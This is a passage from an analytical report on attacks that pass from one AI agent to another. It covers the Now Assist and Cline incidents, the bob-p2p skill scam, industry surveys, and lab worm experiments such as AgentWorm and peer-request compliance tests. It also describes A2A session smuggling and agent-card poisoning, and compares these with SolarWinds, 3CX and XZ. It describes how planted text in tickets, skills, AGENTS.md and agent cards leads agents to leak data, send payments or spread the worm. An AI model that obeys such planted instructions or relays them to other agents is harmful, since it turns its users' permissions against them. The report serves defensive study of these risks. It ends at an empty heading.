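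The agents could do this because they ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the person who had written the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give the attacker's account the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. Checking each action against the permissions of the person who started the conversation would not have helped, since that person was an administrator.

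When Costello contacted ServiceNow, its security staff replied that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation. This position has some merit, because customers can put agents in separate teams and require a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. Costello says the attacks succeed only where tools run without such approval. The default settings let the agents find each other, but the attack also depended on how much freedom an administrator had given them. Still, if the behaviour is intended, ServiceNow has no flaw to fix, and protection depends on each customer learning about the settings and changing them.

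The Now Assist test weakens Pillar's claim to the first case in production, because it has the same four steps as the Google chain and AppOmni published it first. Pillar can answer that Costello tested a product with agents and tickets set up for the purpose, whereas the Google agents were already at work in a repository that outsiders could reach. That difference is real but rather small, because Lisichkin also ran the first chain in a replica. Pillar has a good claim to the first published chain in an identified live system, but a poor claim to discovering that one agent can be turned against another in software that companies use. On a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON, Lisichkin made the more modest claim that it was "one of the first documented" paths of this kind towards a software supply-chain compromise, which is consistent with the Now Assist case.

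### The Cline release

A triage agent was probably the entry point for an attack in early 2026 on Cline, a popular open-source coding agent developed on GitHub. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers had added the triage agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run commands on the machine that hosted the job.

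The triage agent had limited permissions and no access to the credentials that Cline used to publish software. But GitHub lets a repository's automated jobs share a store of saved files, called the build cache. Someone who controlled the triage agent could plant tampered files there, and the job that published Cline's nightly test versions would load them. That job had the publishing credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that this route was open for seven weeks.

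The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, according to his account in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He went public on February 9, after several further attempts to reach someone had failed. Cline removed the triage agent within half an hour and began to replace its credentials. Khan had also pointed out that keeping separate credentials for the nightly versions gave little protection, because they carried the same publishing rights as those for the main product.

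Cline then deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install its command-line version, and left the exposed one active. On February 10 an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials. On February 17 someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0, which matched the previous release except for an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

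The company grith.ai counted about 4,000 downloads in the attack, the figure usually cited for its reach. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the figure under a headline taken from grith.ai. The number of machines may differ from the number of downloads, since one developer may download a package twice and automated systems download packages too. Cline gave no count in its post-mortem and described the impact as low, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no theft of user data.

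The evidence that the intruder came through the triage agent is strong but circumstantial. Khan saw signs of cache tampering in failed jobs between January 31 and February 3, and called the triage agent the most obvious way in, but was not sure of it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reports recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue was dated January 28, and its title contained planted text that resembled Khan's own experiments. Those experiments had been visible in a public copy of the repository, so someone could have used Khan's method almost two weeks before Khan published it. The planted text pointed to code that downloaded a further script, but Bargury could not recover that script, so what it did can only be inferred.

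Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, because the same account had attacked a test repository that New Relic had set up for such hunters, and the software it added to Cline was harmless. This is plausible, but the account's owner remains unknown. Bargury investigated with an AI tool and published within two days of the release, so it makes sense to rely more on the archived issue than on the guess about motive.

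The Cline case does not fit the four-step definition, although Bargury's title suggests an attack between agents. The first step occurred when the attacker's text entered the triage agent's context. The agent then ran the attacker's code, which tampered with the cache. The publishing job that loaded the result was an ordinary fixed program with no language model. OpenClaw is an agent, but here it was only the payload. Because no agent relied on another agent's output, this was a prompt injection against one agent followed by a conventional supply-chain attack.

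The Google and Cline attacks both began with a public triage agent that anyone could address, and both sought the authority of a different automated job. The job that received the attacker's text was an agent at Google and a script at Cline. If a company replaced its publishing script with an agent, an attack like Cline's would become one like Google's, but the company's exposure would not change much. The Cline attack, which needed only one agent, is the only one of these known to have reached customers.

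### The bob-p2p skill

In February 2026 Somalkar and Regalado, of Straiker, described another attack that targeted agents from the start, a cryptocurrency scam that was still running. Its operator had published a skill called bob-p2p on ClawHub, the marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw agents. The operator presented the skill as a way to access a decentralised market for online services, but it contained instructions for agents to store the private keys to their users' cryptocurrency wallets in an unprotected file, buy a worthless token called $BOB, and send payments through servers that the operator controlled.

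The operator promoted the skill on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the name BobVonNeumann. Straiker concluded that this supposed agent was a person because somebody had to register the servers and the developer account. The operator had published a second skill, which generated images, perhaps to look respectable. Straiker also found that the wallet behind the payment servers had received money from the wallet that created the token, which is good evidence that one person or group ran the whole scheme.

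It is much less clear that the scheme worked. Straiker does not say how many victims there were. It estimated the token's total market value at about $2,400, so few people or agents can have spent much on it. One of the two payment servers was offline, and the other listed no services. Straiker documents no theft using someone's private keys, though an attacker who had them could steal far more than the price of a few tokens.

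Whether this was an agent-to-agent attack depends on what happened after the first installation. A person wrote the posts, so an agent that read one and installed the skill was only the first agent in the chain. Regalado told SecurityWeek that the compromise then spread "through automated agent collaboration, shared workflows, and dependency chains" without further human involvement. If one agent did pass the skill's instructions to another, and the second followed them, that part of the campaign fully meets the definition. But Straiker's own report does not document any such transfer. The bob-p2p case is good evidence that criminals write for agents, but so far it is only weak evidence that agents pass the malicious instructions to each other.

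### The Hugging Face breach

The breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, does not clearly belong to this class of attack. Pillar Security discussed it in a July 2026 blog post, *Our CTF Mapped an AI Killchain*. A kill chain is the sequence of steps an intruder takes from first access to final damage. An AI system that carries out those steps, as the intruder or the intruder's tool, can do extremely serious harm without any agent trusting another. *チェック・ポイント・リサーチ、AI脅威動向レポートを発表* (2026), a Japanese press release from the security company Check Point, mentions incidents in which AI models left their intended test environments and reached production systems. Those incidents also do not require one agent to trust another. To count either case as an agent-to-agent supply-chain attack, an investigator would have to identify the agent that relayed the attacker's content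 and the agent that relied on it.

### How common the attacks are

None of the real attacks described here has a public record of all four steps. The two chains that clearly include all four, at Google and in Now Assist, are demonstrations by researchers. The security industry cites far larger numbers, but those are counts of other things.

SecurityWeek reported that Straiker examined 3,505 skills on ClawHub and found 71 that were overtly malicious, or about 2%, and another 73 with high-risk behaviour. Together they make up about 4%, though Straiker itself reported "around five percent". The malicious skills included programs that steal passwords from a browser, which attack the owner's computer as conventional malware does. The count covers skills on offer, so it doesn't show how many agents installed them or whether any agent passed one on.

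It is also out of date. After the reports of February 2026, ClawHub began scanning skills for malware and blocking those that failed. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and still found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. ClawHub removed them after learning of them. The difference between 71 and five does not measure the improvement, because the two companies searched in different ways and Unit 42 was looking for what the scans had missed.

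Check Point's reports from 2026 mostly cover threats other than agent-to-agent attacks. *AI Is Running Cyber Attacks, Says Report* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the main finding of Check Point's July study as a shift from AI that assists attackers to AI that runs entire operations. The September press release adds that criminals are targeting AI systems on a large scale. An attacker's use of AI is little evidence of how often one company's agents mislead another's, and an attack on an AI system may stop at the first agent. A count of prompt injections would have the same limitation unless it recorded what happened after each one.

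The survey with the most detail on its method comes from IRONSCALES, which sells AI-based email security. The polling company Censuswide questioned 501 IT and security managers in September 2026, all at American companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. Of these, 77% said that an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% reported a confirmed case. The headline of IRONSCALES's press release, *77% of Organizations Experienced Agentic AI-Related Security Incidents in the Past Year* (2026), uses the 77% figure, which includes cases that respondents only suspected.

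The company's chief executive told Hinton (2026), in *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, that an AI tool summarising a phishing email counted as an incident even if nobody acted on the summary. Of the 384 companies that reported any incident, 42% reported an AI tool summarising or acting on a malicious email, the most common type. The next most common, at 41%, was an attacker's use of an AI tool in a phishing attempt, which need not involve the victim's agents.

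In the more serious categories, about a third of the 384 companies said that an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, and a similar share said that one had wrongly triggered a payment, ticket, workflow or system change. Hinton calculates that each is about a quarter of all respondents, again including suspected cases. IRONSCALES had no data on financial losses. None of these figures separates cases where an agent read a bad email itself from cases where it received bad information from another agent.

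The survey gives better evidence on exposure. Among companies that use agents, 49% give them access to email and messaging, and 30% give them access to finance, billing, procurement or payment systems. If the agent that reads email can pass tasks to the agent that makes payments, an attacker could use the first to reach the second. The survey doesn't show how many companies have connected the two.

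Other surveys from the same months gave different totals. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reported a figure from ServiceNow, the maker of Now Assist. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covered research by the software company Gravitee. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported a survey by the research firm EMA. EMA's measure doesn't require an attacker, because an agent can exceed its task by mistake. These totals can't all measure the same thing. They suggest that trouble with agents is common, but it would be wrong to treat any of them as a rate of attacks between agents.

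The number of documented attacks may also be too low. To identify an attack, a company has to connect the final action with text that a different agent read earlier, perhaps at another firm, and handoffs tend to remove the information needed to make that connection. In the Now Assist test, the agents worked with the administrator's own permissions, so an investigator who checked only the access log might find nothing more unusual than an administrator opening a ticket.

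## Laboratory experiments on spread between agents

Experiments can measure how often text planted with one agent affects a second, and how far it spreads after that, which the public record of real attacks doesn't show. The first experiments, in 2024, imitated the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In Morris II, an attacker sent an email containing instructions that told AI email assistants to copy them. Each assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the instructions to the next assistant. In *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, agents within a single multi-agent system passed such instructions to one another. *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), reported that more capable models spread such instructions more effectively.

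Both experiments used small simulated systems, and the Morris II worm stopped working once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. Later researchers attacked software that people use, stored the instructions permanently in an agent's files and tracked them through several handoffs. The route that *Prompt Infection* used, free text passed between agents, is common in at least one field. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found it in ten of the 15 academic designs for AI trading systems it examined.

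### AgentWorm

The largest of the later experiments is *AgentWorm*, by researchers at universities in China and Singapore. They ran several copies of OpenClaw, with unmodified code and default settings, on one isolated machine. The agents shared no files and could reach each other only through a simulated chat channel. An OpenClaw agent loads its standing instructions from AGENTS.md every time it starts, so anything written into that file stays in force. Each trial had four stages:

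1. The researchers infected one agent by hand.
2. That agent tried to get a second agent to write the worm's instructions into its own AGENTS.md. It had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation.
3. The researchers restarted the second agent and checked whether it carried out the worm's payload, meaning the harmful task.
4. They sent the second agent a routine message in a new channel and checked whether its reply passed the worm on.

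A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried out the payload and passed the worm on. The worm travelled by one of three routes: a link to a web page, a skill that the first agent recommended, or text copied into the chat. Its payload gathered information about the host computer, wasted the computer's resources or fetched further orders from the attacker's website. The researchers ran each combination of route and payload 50 times on each of five models, which makes 2,250 trials. The attack success rates were as follows:

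| Model | Link | Skill | Copied text | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The overall rate of 63% is the unweighted average of five models' rates, which range from 40% to 84%, so it is a poor estimate for a company that uses only one of them. It also depends on the retries, since the models averaged about 46% on the first attempt.

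Attacks through skills succeeded most often overall, at 82%. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through links and copied text but failed to stop 90% of those through skills. The researchers scripted parts of the test, including the pre-installed skill packages, so the 82% may not account for agents that would have declined to install the skill. Kimi-K2.5 stopped almost half of the attacks through skills, so the paper's phrase "universally vulnerable" is a little too strong.

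The worm's success appears to have depended on its payload, although the paper concludes that it did not. The success rate was 69% for gathering information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for fetching orders. With GLM-5 and copied text, the rate was 62% for gathering information but only 16% for fetching orders. Models evidently do check the instructions in a message, though many do not check them carefully enough.

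Some agents spread the worm without carrying out its payload. Kimi-K2.5 agents saved the worm's instructions in 65% of trials and passed them on in 55%, but carried out the payload in only 48%. In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the instructions in AGENTS.md after five restarts.

### Why links and skills travel further than copied text

To follow the worm beyond the second agent, the researchers started 90 chains, 30 for each route, and let each run for up to five handoffs. Chains that spread through skills lasted 4.8 handoffs on average, compared with 4.1 for links and 3.0 for copied text.

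Worms spread better through links and skills than through copied text because the worm itself never passes through a model. The infected agent only has to mention an address or the name of a package, and the next agent downloads exactly the same file. With copied text, the model writes the worm out again at every handoff, and small changes add up. In the experiment, an order from a coordinator gradually became a suggestion from a peer, and the directions for changing AGENTS.md became vaguer. Handoffs weaken legitimate warnings in the same way.

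This loss can be measured against the single trials, where MiniMax-M2.5 agents saved the worm in 89% of trials with links, 97% with skills and 100% with copied text. In the chains, the success rate per handoff was similar for links (86%) and skills (96%), but only 74% for copied text. MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model, was the most compliant of the five, so chains on the other models would probably have been shorter.

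If a worm relies on a link or a skill, taking down the page or package stops all later infections from it, but a worm that spreads as copied text has no central source to remove. The researchers point out that the text's changing wording also makes it harder for a filter to recognise.

They then tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a separate product with its own code. The original version failed because Hermes scans skills before installing them and loads a skill's full text only when an agent needs it. After the researchers adapted the worm to get past both obstacles, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. The weakness therefore extends beyond OpenClaw, though a product's design affects how easy it is to exploit.

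*AgentWorm* gives several reasons to expect slower spread outside the laboratory. Real channels carry many messages from people and other agents, which make the worm's message less prominent in an agent's context. A person may notice one agent asking another to change its configuration and intervene. Some operators restrict what their agents can do, and chat platforms limit the length and format of messages or moderate their content. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not measure how much any of them would slow the worm.

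### Crossing from one framework to another

The worm had to be adapted for Hermes, but one that works unchanged on several kinds of agent could spread much more widely. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested this on three open-source agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents. They first wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for files that an agent can write to and that the software later loads into a model's context. It found 31 such files across the three frameworks (11, 12 and 8).

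The attack uses files of pending tasks, which many agents check on a schedule. An attacker posts a message in a channel, and an agent that reads it saves some of the content in its task file. At the next scheduled check, the agent treats that content as part of its own work and posts it in a shared channel, where another agent reads it. After the first message, the attack spreads without anyone clicking on anything or sending another request.

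The worm infected a chain of three agents on each framework, and in a fourth chain it spread from one framework to another without adaptation. Zha and Wang also had an agent with few permissions infect one that could run commands and use the network. The second agent carried out the attacker's instructions using its own permissions, which completes the four steps of an agent-to-agent supply-chain attack.

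The study shows that a worm can cross between frameworks, but it does not yet establish how often one would. It reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small, older models, complied 100% of the time, over one handoff and over several, but does not give the number of trials. The paper also withholds the names of the frameworks and the wording of the attacks while the developers work on fixes. This is responsible, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment.

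Two of its findings complicate earlier ones. The first concerns the loss of meaning in copied text. Zha and Wang used language models to draft attack texts, put the drafts through simulated summaries and paraphrases, and kept those that survived best. These texts retained more of their purpose than ordinary ones did, although the paper gives no figures. If this result is right, the 74% per handoff in *AgentWorm* reflects the particular text its researchers used, and an attacker who selected texts this way could do better.

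Agents in all three frameworks also obeyed planted text more often when the software loaded it as part of the user's prompt than as part of the system message, although models are supposed to give the system message more weight. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat the user's text as the task and system text as background, and that they give extra weight to whatever they read last. The paper describes compliance only as "high" and "lower", so the difference still needs to be measured. Most handoffs between agents already put text at the user level, so if the result holds, an attacker would gain little by getting it any higher.

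### Requests from a peer

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether a model obeys another agent more readily than it obeys a user or a document. They tried to make a model install malware that gives an outsider control of the computer. In the direct version of the attack, a user gave the model text containing the malicious command. In another version, the model retrieved a document with the command hidden in it. In the peer version, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which could run commands, to carry out the request.

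Sources cite two figures for the peer version, 82.4% and 100%, both of which are percentages of models, not of attempts. In the first version of the paper, 14 of 17 models (82.4%) ran the command for a peer. The current version leaves out Llama 3 8B, adds GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that all 18 models complied.

The main reason for the rise is that the researchers tried harder. The first version used one prompt, while the current one used six and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. The detailed results allow a fairer comparison:

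| Route | First version | Current version, same prompt | Current version, any of six prompts | Current version, average of six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 41% | 50% | 94% | 74% |
| Poisoned document | 53% | 50% | 83% | 58% |
| Request from a peer | 82% | 83% | 100% | 81% |

With the original prompt, the newer results are close to the old ones, but averaged over all six prompts, the peer's advantage over a direct request shrinks from 41 percentage points to about 7. Wording also mattered a great deal. One prompt worked on all 18 models when it came from a peer, while another worked on only nine. The 100% therefore means that every model did what a peer asked under at least one wording, not that models always do so.

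Some evidence still suggests that the source matters. In the first version, six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, refused the command whether it came from a user or a document, but ran it when it came from a peer agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused it only when it came from a peer agent.

But the experiment does not isolate trust as well as the researchers claim. In the direct test, they asked the model to judge whether the text looked malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. In the peer test, they told the second agent in its standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The second agent also received the command without the suspicious text that had surrounded it in the document. It may have complied because the request looked like ordinary work, and might have done the same for a user who phrased it that way. The danger to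 a company is the same in either case, but training models to be wary of other agents would help less if the second agent complied because the suspicious text was missing.

In a smaller test, a handoff between agents stopped one type of attack. The researchers gave agents a tool that could only check whether another computer responds, and hid the malicious command after the address. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three models tested, but the peer attack failed because the second agent extracted only the address and ignored the rest. When the researchers replaced the tool with one that had more options, the peer attack succeeded on all three models again.

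*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) ranks the routes differently. In its system of six agents, attacks succeeded in 19% of cases when they came directly from a user, 31% when they came in messages between agents and 43% when they came in tool output. Attacks that cascaded through several agents succeeded in 28% of cases, the lowest rate among the indirect routes, but did the most damage when they succeeded. Messages between agents were again more effective than direct requests, but these results do not support treating them as the most dangerous route in every system.

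### False conclusions

The attacks described so far all tried to pass on an instruction. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested the spread of a false belief, which is closer to the fake bank account in the supplier example. An attacking agent tried to mislead a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' findings. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. The researchers tested five models from three developers as the aggregator, each on 150 to 180 items.

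When the worker had fallen for the attack, the aggregator repeated the false conclusion in 751 of 757 cases (99%). This rate is far higher than most of those for instructions, and it varied little between models. It measures only the second half of the attack, because it excludes cases where the worker resisted. It is also unsurprising, since an aggregator with no other source cannot check the report. When the aggregator was also given the source, the errors disappeared. A stronger model as the aggregator would therefore help little unless it also had access to the source.

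An older and much smaller experiment had a different result. Qiao and colleagues put three agents in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. In one run, a planted prompt made that agent reveal it, but the other two did not repeat it. The researchers ran each test only three to five times, on a small Llama 3 model, and nobody had asked the other agents to report what they received. An aggregator is designed to repeat what it receives, so it makes sense that false information spreads more easily through one than in a conversation.

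### Demonstrations over A2A

The best-known attacks over A2A are demonstrations with no measured success rate. Unit 42 published one of them, agent session smuggling, in October 2025. Its researchers set up a financial assistant that served a user and passed requests for news to a malicious research assistant. Both assistants used Google's Agent Development Kit, according to eSecurity Planet. A2A lets a remote agent ask follow-up questions before it finishes a task, and the attack takes place during that exchange.

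In one demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on the AI market. The research assistant replied with harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation in its answers. In the other, the research assistant sent extra instructions before it delivered the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The user of an ordinary chat product would have seen only the news summary.

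Unit 42 says that the technique exploits trust between agents rather than a flaw in A2A, and that it has not seen criminals use the technique. Because A2A lets agents hold a conversation and remember it, a malicious agent can read each answer and adjust its next message, whereas a poisoned document offers only one chance to mislead an agent. The second demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, although the first showed a way to discover them.

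*Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by the testing equipment maker Keysight, describes an attack that begins before the agents start a conversation. A host agent in a simulated booking service had collected the agent cards of several possible partners. The description on one card, from a hotel booking agent, contained planted instructions. When a user asked for a room, the host's software put all the cards into the model's context together with the user's name, travel dates and payment card details. The model first sent those details to the attacker's address and then passed the booking to the hotel agent as usual, so nothing in the completed booking would have alerted the user.

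The system was easy to exploit because the host agent could send data to any web address and run code, which a booking service hardly needs. Keysight does not report which model it used or how many attempts it made, and its article promotes a product that simulates the same attack. The demonstration is still plausible, because the attack requires only a model that reads a stranger's description alongside a customer's payment details.

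A malicious card can also divert work that should have gone to another agent. *Agent In the Middle*, by the security services company LevelBlue, describes a test with four dummy agents, one of which had a card describing it as good at everything. When asked to convert pounds into dollars, the host's model identified the currency agent as the obvious choice but then selected the agent described as good at everything. This result comes from a single question to an unnamed model.

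Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 requests to book flights, along with the legitimate booking agent's card and a copy with altered wording. The models chose the card with the more positive description about 98% of the time, and the one with the longer description about 90% of the time. None of the cards contained an instruction, so a filter for planted instructions would have passed them all.

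### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved quickly since. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested newer models, but neither repeated the *AgentWorm* trials or the peer comparison.

*Mind Viruses* (August 2026) describes attempts to spread self-copying ideas among agents on a simulated social network. Part of the study targeted SOUL.md, the file that sets an agent's personality. The researchers had only mild success, and only after they used a script to write to the file instead of relying on the agent to copy the text faithfully. With the script, their best text got through one handoff about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, but it did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5. They did not test a second handoff. They concluded that a very powerful "mind virus" is currently very unlikely to appear outside the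 laboratory.

The differences between models are encouraging, but even a 5% rate could sustain an outbreak on a public network if each infected agent's posts reached more than 20 others and the rate held at later handoffs. The researchers also wrote the text to attack Gemini 3 Flash, so someone targeting GPT-5.4 might find more effective text.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) reports less reassuring results for assistants that keep memories and read each other's shared files. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A planted file infected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Several assistants could read the file in each run, so these figures are not rates per handoff. The models differed much more in how often the infection then spread further.

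The study separates assistants that adopted the attacker's goal from those that also kept the instruction to spread it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 0.98 and 0.71, because assistants often kept the goal but reworded the instruction. Rewording also limited the spread of copied text in *AgentWorm*. An assistant that no longer spreads the attack may therefore still be pursuing the attacker's goal.

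The researchers also ran larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three planted files. A few assistants and files caused most of the spread. How far an infection spread depended little on the kind of work the assistants did or how busy they were, and much more on the particular simulated workplace. This suggests that a company would learn less from an average success rate than from knowing which few agents the others read from.

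### Laboratory conditions

Most of the experiments left the software on its default settings. This probably distorts the results less than it seems to, since the configuration survey in *AgentWorm* suggests that many operators never change the defaults. A bigger problem is that the agents in these tests had little else to read, whereas an agent in a busy company might receive the attacker's message among hundreds of others, or never open it. Lupinacci and colleagues made retrieval more likely by placing the whole malicious message in a single passage of the document.

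The attackers also knew a lot about their targets. Zha and Wang had the full source code, and Unit 42 built both agents in its demonstrations. Outsiders can study OpenClaw just as closely because it is open source, and Lisichkin could read Google's automated jobs in a public repository. A company's private agents are harder to study, so attacks on them would probably fail more often at first.

Nobody was defending the systems either, whether by reading the logs, questioning an unexpected share purchase or switching off an agent that had begun to send strange messages. For these reasons, the measured rates are probably higher than a well-run company would experience.

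Other conditions made the attacks less likely to succeed. *AgentWorm* used fixed message templates, while a real attacker can rewrite a text until it works, as Lisichkin did after the triage model ignored the first attempt. An attacker also loses very little when an attempt fails. In an A2A test by Qiao and colleagues, a request for a secret failed in all five runs when the researchers made it once, but succeeded in three of five when they repeated it up to 15 times. A success rate for one attempt therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

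None of these experiments connected the working agents of two real companies. The closest are the A2A demonstrations, where one team built both sides. No one has yet measured a rate for an attack like the one on the buyer in the supplier example.

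## Comparison with earlier supply-chain attacks

Companies already have defences against supply-chain attacks, including tools that list a program's components, check its signatures and record how it was built. How much these help against attacks between agents depends on how new those attacks are. The security vendors who find them tend to call them new. Chu agrees, and claims that threats such as one compromised agent corrupting a whole network because its peers trust it have no direct analogue in traditional software security. Investigators, victims and officials have described in detail how earlier attacks worked, so their accounts can be used to test this claim.

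### Four attacks on software

The SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through Orion, a network management program that administrators often give very broad access. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), they inserted a malicious version of one file into SolarWinds' production process, where it received the company's genuine signature. Once installed, the file contacted the attackers' server and disguised its traffic as Orion's own. The attackers intruded further at only some of the organisations that had the file. They had been breaking into networks since at least March 2020, and in December CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected machines. SolarWinds (2021) identified the affected builds, and an organisation with the file but no sign of further intrusion could rebuild Orion from a clean version. Rebuilding did not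 shut the attackers out everywhere, because they had also entered some networks by guessing passwords. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attack on 3CX, which makes phone and video-conferencing software, began with a different company's product. According to the security firm Mandiant, whose findings 3CX published in *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a program for financial traders, on a personal computer in 2022. The installer came from the maker's website and had a valid signature, but it contained malware. The attackers stole the employee's work login, entered 3CX's network two days after infecting the computer, and eventually took over the systems that built the company's Windows and Mac software. Customers then received a legitimate, signed program, as Galinkin, Samuels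 and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Backdoored 3CXDesktopApp Installer Used in Active Threat Campaign*. MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, calls this the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise triggering another. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, though the attack affected only some of their systems. The attack ended after security firms warned about it in March 2023. According to SecurityWeek, Google had reported a year earlier that the website of X_TRADER's maker was serving malware.

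XZ Utils is a free compression library used in Linux, and the person who attacked it was one of its maintainers. Larhzu (2024), the project's other maintainer, confirmed that someone known as Jia Tan had created and signed the two releases that contained a backdoor. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes earlier messages, probably from fake accounts, that pressed Larhzu to give Jia Tan more control. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, exposed the backdoor after noticing that remote logins used too much processor time; in Freund's test, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The login program did not use XZ Utils directly, but several versions of Linux had modified it to work with another component that did. When Freund exposed the backdoor, the malicious releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. Larhzu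 published clean releases two months later.

The fourth attack, in September 2025, used self-spreading malware known as Shai-Hulud to infect packages on npm, the registry that also distributed Cline. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 500 infected packages. The malware searched a developer's machine for credentials, sent them to the attacker, then logged in to npm as that developer and published infected versions of other packages. CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials and to look for affected versions in their lock files, which record the exact version of every package a program uses. It also advised them to go back to versions published before September 16. New waves followed in 2026. In one, according to Unit 42, the attackers published 84 malicious package files within six minutes.

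### Salesloft Drift

The 2025 breach at Salesloft, a sales software company, falls between these attacks and the ones that pass through agents. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chat agent that customers had connected to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection used a token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password. According to Salesloft's own account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.

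The intruders used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. They copied large amounts of data out of Salesforce and searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later Google found that the theft extended to other Drift connections, including one to email, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

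The intruders held Drift's credentials and could use them directly, so no agent misled another in this case. The breach still resembles an agent-to-agent attack in the authority it exploited. Hundreds of companies had given one supplier's agent standing access to their records, and the intruders exploited all of that access by compromising the supplier once. An attacker might have reached some of the same records through the agent itself by planting text in a Drift conversation, but the published accounts do not describe such an attack.

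### The attacks compared

The table compares these five cases with agent-to-agent attacks. The hash in the third row is a short value computed from a file's contents, which changes if anything in the file changes.

| | SolarWinds | 3CX | XZ Utils | npm worm | Salesloft Drift | Agent-to-agent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker poisons | A file in Orion | A trading program, then the 3CX app | Two releases of a library | Published packages | Nothing; the attacker steals tokens | Text that one agent passes to another |
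| Is the dependency declared in advance? | Yes | The app, but not the trading program | Yes, though the login program used it indirectly | Yes | Yes, as a connected service | Sometimes the partner agent, but not what it reads |
| Does it have a fixed version or hash? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless it is a file such as a skill |
| What does a valid signature or credential prove? | The file has SolarWinds' signature | Each program has its maker's signature | Jia Tan signed the release | A developer's account published the package | The customer gave Drift access | Which agent sent the message |
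| How does it spread? | Through a vendor's software | Through a download, a stolen login and a vendor's software | Through versions of Linux | Automatically, with stolen credentials | It does not; one theft exposes many customers | Agents read the text and reuse it |
| How do victims detect it? | Known file and network traffic | Warnings from security firms | Slow logins, then version numbers | Lock files and stored copies | Logs of what Drift's account did | By tracing an action back to text that another agent read |
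| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, by a clean rebuild | Yes, by replacing the app | Yes, by a clean release | Partly; copies and stolen credentials remain | The tokens, but not the data | Only if someone can find every copy |

In all four software attacks, victims could look for a particular file. Drift's customers had no such file, but they could review the activity of one named account. A company deceived by another firm's agent may have neither to check, because the harmful text can differ in every message and the company's own agent acts on it.

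### What the certificates certify

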